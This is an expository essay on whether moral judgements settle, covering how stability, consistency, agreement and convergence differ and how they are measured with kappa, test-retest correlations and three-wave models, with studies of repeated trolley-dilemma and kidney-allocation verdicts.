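# Whether moral judgements converge, and how convergence is measured

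## What it means for moral judgements to settle

A moral judgement is a verdict that an act, a policy or a person is right, wrong, permissible, better or worse. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether people could come to share such verdicts. Psychologists have only recently begun to check whether one person keeps the same verdict from week to week, and researchers now ask both questions about language models. All of them are asking whether moral judgements settle, but "settle" has several meanings, and evidence that judgements settle in one sense is often no evidence that they settle in another.

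The trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed, is a simple example. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen. A bystander can throw a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. Suppose a woman judges in March that diverting the trolley is right, and in April that it is wrong. In between, she has read no argument, learned no new fact and talked to nobody about it. Her judgement is unstable, and the change is a reversal, which means she has moved from one verdict to the opposite one on the same case.

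The reversal doesn't show whether her opinions were fully consistent with one another in March and again in April, or whether her neighbours share the first verdict or the second. If the question has a correct answer, she was wrong in at least one of the two months, but we can't tell which from the reversal.

### Five properties that come apart

Stability means that one judge gives the same verdict on the same case at different times. Thomson's verdict was not stable, since in 1985 she held that the bystander may divert the trolley, and in her 2008 paper "Turning the Trolley" she held that he must not. On a survey form her two answers would look just like those of the woman in March and April, but Thomson had an argument for changing hers. Variation that reflects no lasting change of view is noise, and two answers alone are not enough to tell noise from a change of mind.

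A judge's verdicts are consistent when they do not contradict each other or the principles the judge accepts. Thomson's initial views were inconsistent, as *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium* (Rechnitzer 2022) shows. Thomson held that a bystander at a switch may divert a trolley to save five people, that a bystander on a footbridge must not push a large man into its path to save them, and that a judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages. To explain the last two verdicts, Thomson proposed the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. But the bystander at the switch would kill a man by diverting the trolley and would only let five die by doing nothing, so the principle forbids what the first verdict permits. Someone who never noticed this contradiction could hold the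 same views for forty years, so moral judgements can be stable without being consistent.

Thomson did notice the contradiction. In 1985 she resolved it by rejecting the principle and keeping the verdict, and in 2008 she did the reverse. Either change made her views consistent, so consistency alone was not a reason to prefer one over the other.

Settled moral judgements can also be monstrous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* discusses a person who judges that killing at random is morally required. Such a person can accept every implication of his view and hold it unchanged for years. Almost nobody agrees with him, and the consistency of his views is no reason to think he is right.

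Convergence is movement over time, either towards a stable verdict within one judge or towards the same verdict between judges. The first kind can increase disagreement between judges. For example, a fanatic and his horrified neighbour may both start out unsure and become certain of opposite views. Judges can also converge without reaching agreement. If one person thinks the rich must give away a tenth of their income and another thinks half, and after a year of argument they think a fifth and a third, their views are closer but still differ.

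Agreement means that different judges hold the same verdict at a given time, however they came to it. People who grew up under the same rules may have agreed from the start, in which case nothing converged. A steady level of agreement can also hide many individual changes of mind. If sixty people in a hundred approve of an act in March and sixty approve in April, ten may have switched in each direction. Individuals can also be consistent while the group stays divided. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a scarce kidney. For one pair of patients, the answers split almost evenly, yet participants gave their own usual answer about 86% of the time on average.

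Agreement also requires that the judges answer the same question. One society may accept polygamy while another condemns it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that if each verdict tacitly concerns only the society that holds it, the two are compatible, and both societies might even derive them from the same more basic principle.

The last property, correctness, is the hardest to establish. If everyone in a society, including the enslaved, accepted slavery, they would agree and their judgement could be stable, but most people today would say they were all mistaken. Unless such a judgement can be mistaken, a society that abolishes slavery has only changed its customs, not made moral progress.

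Whether people can agree on a moral judgement and still be wrong depends on a dispute in philosophy. Moral realism, as used here, is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. Its opponents include non-cognitivists, who hold that moral claims express attitudes and do not report facts, and error theorists, who hold that moral claims purport to report facts but are never true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) treats the independence clause as optional, and philosophers dispute it, partly because the rightness of an act so often depends on something mental, such as the intention behind it. Without that clause, there can be almost no difference between agreement and correctness. If "wrong" means "forbidden by the standards of the speaker's society", for example, a whole society could misapply its standards, but the standards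 themselves could hardly be wrong.

### What settles, in whom, and under what conditions

A single verdict is the easiest thing to observe, but the weights a person gives to different considerations can change while the verdict stays the same. Suppose a woman choosing between two kidney patients gives one point for each year of life a patient would gain and four points for each dependent child. Patient A would gain ten more years than patient B, but B has two more children, so A wins by ten points to eight. If she later gives four and a half points for each child, A still wins, ten to nine, and a survey that recorded only her choice would show no change. If she gives six points for each child, B wins by twelve to ten.

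Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured both levels for this reason. They gave more than 400 people choices about kidney allocation over three to five sessions, repeating some pairs to see whether people gave the same verdicts. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers and checked whether a person's models from different sessions would make the same choices. Weights can't be observed directly, so findings about them, unlike findings about repeated verdicts, depend on the model representing fairly well how the person decides.

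A whole theory can also change while surprisingly few verdicts change with it. When Thomson returned in 2008 to a solution close to Foot's, she still condemned pushing the man off the footbridge and framing the innocent person. Among the main cases that Rechnitzer reconstructs, Thomson changed her verdict only on the bystander at the switch.

Reflective equilibrium, a term John Rawls introduced, is the state reached when general principles and judgements about cases have been adjusted to each other until they fit. The term also refers to the method of adjustment, which Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe as a back and forth between a person's commitments and the theory meant to systematise them. The equilibrium is provisional, because a new argument can restart the process. It can also be hard to reach. Rechnitzer concludes that Thomson's change of verdict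 is defensible but that her 2008 position was still not in equilibrium. The change did not bring agreement among philosophers either, as a later essay, *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, rejects her new view and offers a different solution.

"Settling" describes different processes depending on whether the judge is a person, a group, a society or a machine. A person can reconsider a judgement, while a society's majority view can change without any member changing their mind, because older people die and younger people grow up with different opinions. A language model whose parameters stay fixed learns nothing between one asking of a question and the next, so if its answer to an identical question changes, the most likely cause is randomness in how it generates text.

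Whether moral judgements settle depends as much on the conditions in which people judge as on who is judging. Almost all the evidence comes from people who are hurried, partly informed and sometimes have a stake in the answer. Rawls wanted moral theory to start from considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and stand to gain nothing from the outcome. Many philosophical arguments concern a more demanding condition, ideal reflection, in which someone is fully informed, makes no reasoning errors and has unlimited time. No experiment has studied anyone in this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a milder standard, the best circumstances that human inquirers could hope for, and calls a disagreement "radical" if it would survive even in those circumstances.

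Whether people agree now is a poor guide to whether they would agree under such conditions. Two people who disagree about the death penalty because they hold different beliefs about its effects might agree if they knew what the effects were. Two others may both oppose a new dam, one because she values the valley and the other because he wrongly believes the dam will flood his town. They may stop agreeing once he learns that it won't.

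### Why stability matters

Moral philosophers use verdicts on cases roughly as scientists use observations. W. D. Ross wrote in 1930 of "the data of ethics", and a philosopher who rejects a theory because it would permit pushing the man off the footbridge is treating her verdict on that case as a datum. If she would have given the opposite verdict a month later for no reason, the verdict is doubtful as evidence. The conflict resembles a disagreement with an equally competent colleague, with the added difficulty that both verdicts are hers, so she cannot dismiss one as coming from someone less able or less well informed. Unless she knows that something distorted her thinking on one of the two days, she has no reason to prefer either verdict.

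The worry applies only to verdicts that change without reason, since the search for reflective equilibrium requires people to revise their verdicts in light of arguments. Rawls also allowed people to set aside judgements they make hesitantly, which should remove some of the least stable ones. Others would remain, because the woman in the trolley case might have been quite sure of her verdict in both months.

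Ordinary people also expect moral views to stay stable, though they don't expect this of tastes. A colleague who calls capital punishment immoral on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday will have to explain himself, but nobody objects if he switches from tea to coffee. Experiments by the psychologist Tamar Kreps and colleagues, published in 2017, support this for public figures. Participants thought leaders who abandoned a moral stance were hypocritical and less deserving of support. This is evidence of what people expect of each other, not of whether they meet that expectation themselves.

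Psychologists often infer a lasting trait from a few moral judgements, and sometimes from one. They may classify a participant as a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total good they produce, because she would kill one person to save five in a sacrificial dilemma, a case in which harming one person would save several others. This inference assumes that she would answer the same way next week, yet in earlier research that Boerstler and colleagues cite, between 8 and 20% of participants reversed their answers to such dilemmas when asked again. These reversals are also a problem for the common idea that stable values such as honesty or fairness lie behind people's verdicts, since stable values should at least produce the same verdict on the same case.

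Designers of AI systems have adopted this assumption, usually without testing it. To build software that helps allocate organs or decides whom a self-driving car should protect in a collision, researchers show people pairs of options, record which they prefer and train a model to predict their choices. They nearly always ask each question only once. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who says one day that a district should spread its medical resources equally across hospitals, and the next day that it should treat as many patients as possible, although nothing relevant has changed. A system trained on the first answer would follow a policy that the doctor rejected a day later, and it is not clear that the doctor really prefers either policy.

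According to Keswani and colleagues, the right response to a changed answer depends on why it changed. A system should follow someone who has thought further and come to value different things, but ignore a change caused by tiredness or inattention. A record of choices seldom shows which happened. Asking several times and averaging the answers is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but it can misrepresent a person who has changed her mind. Suppose the woman choosing between the kidney patients counted each child at four points in March and six in April. The average is five, which makes the two patients tie, although she didn't consider them tied in either month.

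## How stability and agreement are measured

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people whether it is right to divert the trolley, and asks them again a week later. Both times, 60 say yes and 40 say no, but 14 people have switched answers, seven in each direction.

| | Yes in week 2 | No in week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in week 1 | 53 | 7 | 60 |
| No in week 1 | 7 | 33 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

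The totals measure agreement, and they are the same in both weeks. Stability is measured by the reversal rate, the share of people who gave opposite verdicts in the two weeks, which is 14% here.

People who answered by tossing a coin each week would reverse their answers about half the time, so the 14% rate should be compared with 50% rather than 100%. On a rating scale, a change counts as a reversal only if it crosses the midpoint. If 1 means "definitely wrong" and 7 means "definitely right", moving from 3 to 5 is a reversal but moving from 5 to 7 is not, although both are changes of two points.

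### Chance agreement and correlation

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, includes a correction for guessing. It is the share of answers that match, minus the share that would match by chance, divided by the largest value that this difference could have:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, 86% of the answers match. If the second week's answers were unrelated to the first week's but the totals stayed the same, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of people would say yes twice and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% would say no twice. Chance agreement is therefore 52%, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.71. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The formula also works for two judges who rule on the same cases, with each judge's verdicts replacing one week's answers.

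Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the answers are. Suppose 90 people say yes and 10 say no in both weeks, again with seven switching each way. The reversal rate is still 14%, but chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa drops to 0.22. The lower kappa reflects how unstable the minority is, since seven of the ten people who first said no have changed their answer. It therefore matters to a researcher trying to identify a lasting minority, but the reversal rate is the better measure of how often a verdict will flip.

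Raw agreement and kappa can rank results differently. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), the models' verdicts matched 67.6% of the time when the researchers rearranged the instructions, with a kappa of 0.55. Two people who sorted the models' free-form replies into five categories agreed less often, 66.1% of the time, but with a higher kappa of 0.57. The second kappa is higher because chance agreement, calculated from these figures, was about 21%, compared with about 28% in the first comparison.

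When people answer on a scale, researchers usually report the test-retest correlation, which is the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions. It is high if the people who gave higher ratings than others the first time did so again. For the 100 people above, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0, it equals kappa, because the same number of people said yes in both weeks.

According to Saunders (1954), in *On the Stability of Psychological Measures*, instability can change the average score, the spread of scores or the ranking of participants. The correlation between two rounds of answers is mainly useful for detecting changes in ranking. If every participant rated an act one point higher in the second week, the correlation would be 1, although nobody gave the same answer twice. The correlation can also be low when answers barely change, because if nearly everyone rates an act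 6 or 7, a few one-point changes are enough to reorder the participants.

### Many answers from one judge

Response stability is the share of a judge's answers to a case that match their most common answer. With two options, this share lies between 0.5 and 1. Keswani and colleagues showed people six of the study's kidney cases twice in every session, calculated the share for each case and averaged the six results.

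A score well above 0.5 can come from guessing, because a few random answers seldom split evenly. Someone who attended three sessions saw each repeated case six times, and would have scored about 0.66 on average by tossing a coin each time. Response stability also ignores the order of the answers. Choosing patient A five times and then patient B five times gives a score of 0.5, and so does alternating between them for ten answers, although the first pattern looks like a change of mind and the second like noise.

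Normalised entropy is more useful when there are more than two possible verdicts. If there are K possible verdicts, and p₁ is the share of answers that gave the first verdict, p₂ the second, and so on, then:

normalised entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

Normalised entropy is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the possible verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated it from 15 answers to each dilemma, with five possible verdicts about who was at fault. Fourteen identical answers and one different answer would score 0.15. An eight-to-seven split between two verdicts would score 0.43, which looks moderate even though the model is close to choosing between them at random. If the researchers had offered only those two verdicts, the same 15 answers would have scored almost 1, so scores from studies with different numbers of options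 are not comparable.

Entropy also treats all verdicts as equally far apart. A model that switches between blaming the narrator and blaming everyone gets the same score as one that switches between blaming the narrator and blaming the other person. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a simpler measure as well, the share of dilemmas on which three runs all gave the same verdict. This measure is easy to understand but strict, since a model that gave its usual verdict nine times in ten would give the same verdict on all three runs only about 73% of the time.

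All these measures apply to single verdicts. Computer simulations of reflective equilibrium track whole sets of commitments, so they need a measure of the distance between sets.

### Whether people move closer together

Researchers can test for convergence by calculating the variance of people's answers, which is the average squared distance from the group's mean, and checking whether it falls over time. The variance is zero if everyone gives the same answer. However, different distributions of opinion can have the same variance. If seven people each choose a different point on a seven-point scale, the variance of their answers is 4, the same as for a group split evenly between 2 and 6.

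For yes/no answers coded as 1 and 0, the variance depends only on the share who say yes. It is 0.24 when 60% say yes and 0.09 when 90% do, so a fall in variance means only that the majority has grown.

On a rating scale, variance may fall because of a ceiling effect, which occurs when people's views move beyond the highest rating they can give. Suppose three people rate an act 3, 5 and 7 on a scale that stops at 7, and each person's approval then rises by two points. Their ratings should be 5, 7 and 9, but they can only answer 5, 7 and 7. The variance falls from 2.67 to 0.89, although their views are as far apart as before. To test for this, a researcher can check how many answers are at the end of the scale, and whether the variance also falls on questions where the average is near the middle.

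Noise also adds to the variance, so if people answer more carefully in later rounds, the variance falls even when nobody's view has changed. This is a realistic worry because British research, cited in *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* (Antoun and Cernat, 2026), found that people's answers became more consistent as they gained experience of a survey.

### How a third round separates noise from change

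The 14 people who switched in the first example may all have changed their minds, or none of them may have. If nobody's view changed but everyone ticked the wrong box 7.6% of the time, the table would on average be the same, with seven apparent switches in each direction. Correlations are ambiguous in the same way. Rudinger and Rietz (1993), in *Und mal wieder*, point out that a test-retest correlation of 0.60 can come from measuring changing views precisely or from measuring nearly stable views imprecisely.

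A third week of questions helps distinguish slips from real changes of mind, because only lasting changes accumulate. If the switches were slips, about 14% of people would give different answers in weeks 1 and 3, the same as in weeks 1 and 2. If people really changed their minds at this rate every week, and kept each new view until the next change, about 24% would give different answers in weeks 1 and 3.

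The sociologist David Heise turned this idea into formulas in 1969. *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) explains them and applies them to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. In the formulas, each answer is the person's true score at that time plus random error. The true score is the answer the person would have given without the error, whether or not that answer is morally correct. Reliability, R, is the share of the variance in people's answers that comes from their true scores. True stability, s, is the correlation between their true scores in neighbouring rounds.

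An answer's correlation with the true score behind it is √R. The correlation between answers in neighbouring rounds is therefore √R × s × √R, or:

r₁₂ = r₂₃ = Rs

Between rounds 1 and 3 the true scores have had two intervals in which to change, but error still enters only twice, once in each answer:

r₁₃ = Rs²

Dividing the second equation by the first gives s, and R follows:

s = r₁₃ / r₁₂ and R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

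Suppose the correlation between neighbouring rounds is 0.66. If r₁₃, the correlation between the first and third rounds, is also 0.66, then stability (s) is 1 and reliability (R) is 0.66, so true scores didn't change relative to one another and measurement noise caused all the changes in people's relative positions. If r₁₃ is 0.50, s is about 0.76 and R about 0.87, so the question was fairly precise and many people's views shifted. With only two rounds, the correlation would be 0.66 in both cases.

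A person's views can be settled even if their answers keep changing. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, call people "settled" if their answers vary around a fixed baseline. They need at least three survey rounds to distinguish these people from those whose changes last.

Heise's formulas assume that an error in one round is unrelated to errors in the others, which fails if people remember a careless answer and repeat it. They also assume that reliability is the same in every round. Using a single value of s further requires equal change in both intervals. If the change is unequal, the formula for R still holds, and s can be calculated separately for each interval.

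The assumption most likely to fail is that the first round affects the third only through the second. Hout and Hastings suspect that it failed for employment during the recession of 2007–09, because people who had a job in 2006 and lost it by 2008 were probably more likely to be back in work by 2010 than people who had no job in 2006. The assumption could also fail for moral views, since someone might turn against the death penalty after watching a film and then drift back to her old opinion.

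The method treats such a temporary change largely as error, which can be misleading. In *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976) counted the articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years. A four-round version of the model fitted the data very well, but it implied that more than a third of the variance in the counts was error, which was hard to believe of articles counted from a published index. When the researchers added counts from a second index and tried a different model, they estimated the reliability of the counts at about 0.94. They concluded that the original figure of about 0.64 described how well one year's count reflected a chemist's lasting tendency to publish, since the chemists really had published more in some years than in others. Another model fitted the data equally well, so the researchers had to choose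 between them on plausibility. Low reliability in moral judgements can likewise come from sincere verdicts that people held for a day, as well as from careless answers.

*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) shows that the estimates can also have very large sampling variance, especially when true stability is low, and that small departures from the assumed process of change can bias them badly. In the example with r₁₃ = 0.50, a sample of 100 people could easily give 0.43 by chance, and R would then be 1.01, which is impossible. Hout and Hastings obtained five reliabilities near 1.1 and one of 10.0.

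Three correlations are just enough to calculate the unknowns, so they can't also be used to test the model. Hout and Hastings therefore looked at facts that cannot change, such as month of birth, and found stabilities close to 1, as expected. The median reliability was 0.92 for factual questions and 0.66 for attitudes. Reliabilities ranged from 0.76 to 0.90 for questions about abortion and adult sexual behaviour, but the median for questions about race was 0.49. A changed answer to a question about race is therefore weaker evidence of a change of mind than a changed answer about abortion.

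### False stability and false instability

People's judgements can seem more stable than they are because people remember their earlier answers and repeat them. *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) describes a study in which about 70% of people repeated their answers correctly after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. Some of them would have given the same answer anyway, by luck or because they still held the same view. To estimate the effect of memory, researchers can ask people whether they remember their answer. If 60% of those who say they remember can repeat it, compared with 40% of those who say they don't, the 20-point difference is a rough estimate of the effect. This estimate may be too high, since people with firm views may both remember better and change less.

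Rettig and Struminskaya asked members of a German panel to recall answers they had given four months earlier on an 11-point scale. Some could, but far fewer than in studies that repeated a question within one survey. Researchers can reduce the effect of memory by waiting longer, but this leaves more time for people's views to change. Memory may matter less than these results suggest. In a 1992 study they cite, encouraging or discouraging people from repeating their earlier answers made almost no difference to test-retest reliability after 17 to 25 days.

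Coarse scales hide changes in how strongly people hold a view. On a yes-or-no question, a woman who goes from barely approving of an act to being certain that it is right answers yes both times. Merging categories also hides differences. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva reduced their five categories to whether the narrator was to blame or not, agreement between the two human sorters rose from 66.1% to 88.7%. Coarse scales don't necessarily give higher correlations, however. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, found that attitude questions with more options tended to be more reliable, while other studies that Antoun and Cernat cite found the opposite.

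Answers at the end of a scale can look stable because of the ceiling effect, and perhaps also because people remember their earlier answers. Some studies find that people remember extreme answers better, though Rettig and Struminskaya mention one that found no such effect and another that suggests the reverse.

Asking a question can change later answers to it. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence of this for at least some questions. People who have answered several rounds of a survey may therefore no longer be typical of those who never took part.

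Inattention makes people look less stable than they are. If 28 of the 100 people in the first example answered at random and the other 72 never changed their answers, the expected reversal rate would again be 14%. Researchers try to catch careless participants with attention checks, and Keswani and colleagues excluded 183 of their 1,410 participants for failing them. But participants who pass the checks can still become tired and less attentive by the fortieth kidney case.

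Even attentive people reverse their verdicts in ambiguous cases. Keswani and colleagues used each participant's own scoring to estimate how close each pair of patients was, and found that verdicts were less stable for closer pairs. A woman who scores two patients at ten and nine points may reverse her verdict after a tiny fluctuation in how she weighs children against years of life. Her reversal is evidence that she was nearly indifferent between the patients rather than that her values changed.

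### Why no series proves that a view has stopped moving

Even a study that avoided all these errors would cover only a limited number of answers. Suppose a man gives the same verdict ten times out of ten. If his answers are independent, his chance of giving the other verdict each time could still be as high as 26%, because someone with that chance would give the same verdict all ten times in about one of every twenty such tests. More answers lower this upper limit but never bring it to zero.

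Slow change is also easy to miss. If people's average rating rises by a fifth of a point a year on a seven-point scale, it will rise by less than a hundredth of a point during a two-week study. Changes that get smaller over time are only weak evidence that a judgement will settle. If a woman adds half a point to the weight she gives each dependent child, then a third of a point, then a quarter, and so on, the weight will still grow without limit.

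A view may also stay the same only because nothing has happened to change it. Vaisey and Kiley accept that any of the attitudes they studied might undergo lasting change in different circumstances. Researchers can estimate the most that people's views changed during a study, but to conclude that those views have stopped changing, they need a reason to think that nothing later will change them.

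## The same people asked again after days or weeks

The simplest test of stability is to ask people the same moral question twice. Psychologists long did this mainly to check their questionnaires, and few studied the stability of the verdicts for its own sake. *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer et al., 2016) was an exception. In this study, 122 adults read five sacrificial dilemmas and answered yes or no to whether each act was appropriate, and some of them did so again at least eight days later. Each person's average answer correlated at 0.66 between the two sessions, which the researchers considered highly consistent.

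But averages can hide a lot of change. If a man judged five acts in two sessions, approving of only the first two in one session and only the last two in the next, his average would be the same both times even though he had reversed four of his verdicts.

### One verdict in seven

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) looked at each verdict separately. The researchers recruited people online in Britain and the United States, and 288 of them completed two rounds, 6–8 days apart, and passed the attention checks. In each round, participants rated six dilemmas from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "neither". The researchers changed the characters' names between rounds to make people less likely to remember the stories.

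| Dilemma | What the character could do | Ratings that changed | Verdicts that reversed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Make a noise that draws a shark from five swimmers to one | 55% | 16% | 0.62 |
| Gas | Divert poisonous gas from five workers to one | 56% | 20% | 0.55 |
| Footbridge | Push a man in front of a runaway railway car | 48% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Transplant | Kill a patient to give his organs to five others | 30% | 8% | 0.61 |
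| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat so that the rest can escape | 55% | 16% | 0.66 |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the group | 51% | 12% | 0.74 |

Overall, 49% of ratings changed within a week or so, and 14% crossed the midpoint, reversing the verdict. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint, and the remaining changes were only in how strongly people held a view. The average reversal was 3.6 points, well above the minimum of two (from 3 to 5 or back).

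The average correlation was 0.66, the same as in the earlier study. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong call this a replication, but their figure is for ratings of single dilemmas, while the earlier one is for ratings averaged over five dilemmas. An average is usually more stable than the individual ratings in it, so Helzer and colleagues' participants may well have changed individual verdicts more often than the matching figures suggest.

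The transplant case had the fewest reversals but the second-lowest correlation, probably because most people condemned the surgeon, which left little spread in the ratings.

The reversals came from most of the sample, not from a few careless people. More than half of the participants (54%) reversed at least one verdict, and hardly anyone reversed more than three. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse, about 59% would have reversed at least one, so some people were a little more changeable than others.

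### Whether people had reasons for changing

Some people may have thought about the dilemmas during the week and changed their minds. To find out, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third round after another 6–8 days, and 241 of them gave usable answers.

The researchers first checked whether the changes lasted, as changes made for a reason generally should. People who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again. They concluded that changes did not generally persist. The odds ratio alone can't establish this, because it only compares people who had changed with people who hadn't. Most of those who had changed might still have kept their new rating.

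*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), an earlier thesis on the same data, has a more informative figure. People whose ratings moved in the second round moved back about 39% of the distance in the third. On average, they would have moved back half the distance if their views were fixed and their ratings varied randomly around them, and not at all if every change lasted. Assuming that the random variation was equally large in every round, it accounted for nearly four-fifths of the variance in the changes, and lasting changes accounted for the rest.

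The second test used personality measures. If reflection caused the changes, they should be more common among people who are open to revising their beliefs, who enjoy thinking, or who do well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. None of the three measures predicted whether a rating would change. Two of them weakly predicted changes of verdict, but in opposite directions. Answers to the five questions about enjoying thinking correlated so weakly with one another that the result for that measure means little.

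Finally, the researchers asked participants whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study. Nearly half said they had, and 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma as a result. That 16% accounted for only about 17% of the changed ratings between the first two rounds, so they changed their ratings hardly more often than everyone else did.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that most of the changes did not come from reasons. Their evidence supports this, though none of the tests is decisive. People are often wrong about why they judged as they did, and someone who keeps thinking about a hard case could change her mind twice, with a reason each time. The researchers also considered whether people had become more confident by the second round. If so, ratings that stayed on the same side of the midpoint should have become more extreme,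 but only 45% of those that changed did.

### General moral statements

Sacrificial dilemmas are designed to be difficult, so people might be steadier when they judge general statements. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks about five areas of morality, partly through statements such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Two teams gave it to the same people twice, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare their test-retest correlations:

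| Area | Graham and colleagues, 2011 | Curry and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fairness | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Loyalty | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Authority | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Purity | 0.82 | 0.75 |

People were therefore not clearly steadier about general statements than about killing one person to save five. The delay can't explain why the two teams' figures differ so much, because it was about five weeks in the first study and a month in the second. But Graham's participants were 123 students with an average age of 20, while Curry's were 137 adults with an average age of 53. It would be surprising if people in their fifties had less settled views on fairness than students, and a narrower spread of opinion in the older group could also have lowered the correlations.

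Curry's participants also answered a second questionnaire, about seven kinds of cooperation such as helping one's family and returning favours. Their retest correlations on it ranged from 0.66 to 0.87. Over the same month, the same people looked much more stable on one questionnaire than on the other. A retest correlation therefore depends partly on the questions and can't be read as a measure of how settled someone's morality is.

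Rehren reanalysed data collected by the political scientist Peter Hatemi and colleagues from 127 people who judged the Moral Foundations statements three times. Over the two and a half years between the first two rounds, people reversed between 13 and 20% of their verdicts, depending on the area of morality, which is close to the rate for sacrificial dilemmas over one week. If people permanently reversed 14% of their verdicts every week, their answers after two and a half years would match their original ones no better than chance. The comparison is rough because the statements and the dilemmas are different questions, but the answers matched so much better than chance that most of the weekly reversals must be temporary.

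### Choosing between kidney patients

Boerstler and colleagues wanted to know whether verdicts are steadier when someone has to act either way, such as a doctor with one kidney and two patients, than in sacrificial dilemmas, where someone decides whether to act. They asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The results come from the 19 and 52 people who answered at least half of the questions. Six pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers varied the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repetition less noticeable.

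Three of the repeated pairs in the second study were easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and be able to work 30 hours a week, while the second would gain 10 years, would be unable to work and was morbidly obese. Nearly everyone chose the first patient every time. On each of the easy pairs, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time.

The other three pairs were controversial. In one, patient A would gain 10 years and had an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years and be able to work longer hours, but was obese and had spent less time on the waiting list. Participants gave their usual answer to these three pairs about 86–88% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. The first study described patients by fewer features, and only one of its pairs really divided people, with stability of about 90%.

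These percentages measure how often people departed from their usual answer, whereas the 14% reversal rate for sacrificial dilemmas measures how often their answers differed between two occasions. Someone who gives her usual answer nine times in ten will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions 18% of the time, because either answer might be the unusual one. By the same calculation, verdicts on the controversial kidney pairs differed between two occasions about 20% of the time, so they were less stable than verdicts on the dilemmas.

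Keswani and colleagues repeated the design with 404 participants who completed at least three of five planned sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on the two pairs in which one patient was better on seven of the eight features. Tossing a coin would produce a departure rate of only about 34% over three sessions, so the 20% rate on the hardest pairs is closer to guessing than it may seem.

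Stability on the easier pairs was lower than in the earlier study. This may be because the trade-offs were harder, or because Boerstler and colleagues accepted only experienced survey-takers with excellent records.

### Whether the decision rules changed

Repeated pairs made up only a tenth of the questions in the first kidney study and a fifth in the second. To use the other answers as well, Boerstler and colleagues trained a model on each participant's answers from each session, then compared the models' choices on every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Models can differ even when the person's rule stays the same, because each learns from only 60 answers. The researchers therefore simulated participants who applied one fixed rule perfectly, and models of these participants agreed on 89% of pairs. If people's own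 rules are as easy to learn as the simulated one, real instability reduced agreement by closer to 9 points than to 20.

Models of two different people made the same prediction for about 73% of pairs. Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. But the comparison understates the difference, because they trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions and the models of the same person on single sessions. The single-session models were less accurate, so their predictions were more likely to differ by chance.

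Keswani and colleagues asked whether a person's rule drifts over time. The longer the interval between two sessions, the less the models from those sessions agreed, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). They then divided participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their verdicts and the stability of their fitted rules:

| | Steadier rule | Less steady rule |
|---|---|---|
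| Steadier verdicts | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady verdicts | 55 people | 153 people |

A median split labels about half of the people "unstable" however stable they are, so the table doesn't show how many people were unstable in absolute terms. It is more useful for comparing how the groups behaved.

Both groups with steadier verdicts simplified their rules as the sessions went on, relying more and more on the feature that mattered most to them, such as the years of life a patient would gain. This could be fatigue or learning, since either would produce the same choices. Each session took about 22 minutes, and it is easier to look at one number than at eight. But someone who has never thought about kidney allocation might also begin by considering everything and discover after a hundred cases that she mostly cares about one thing.

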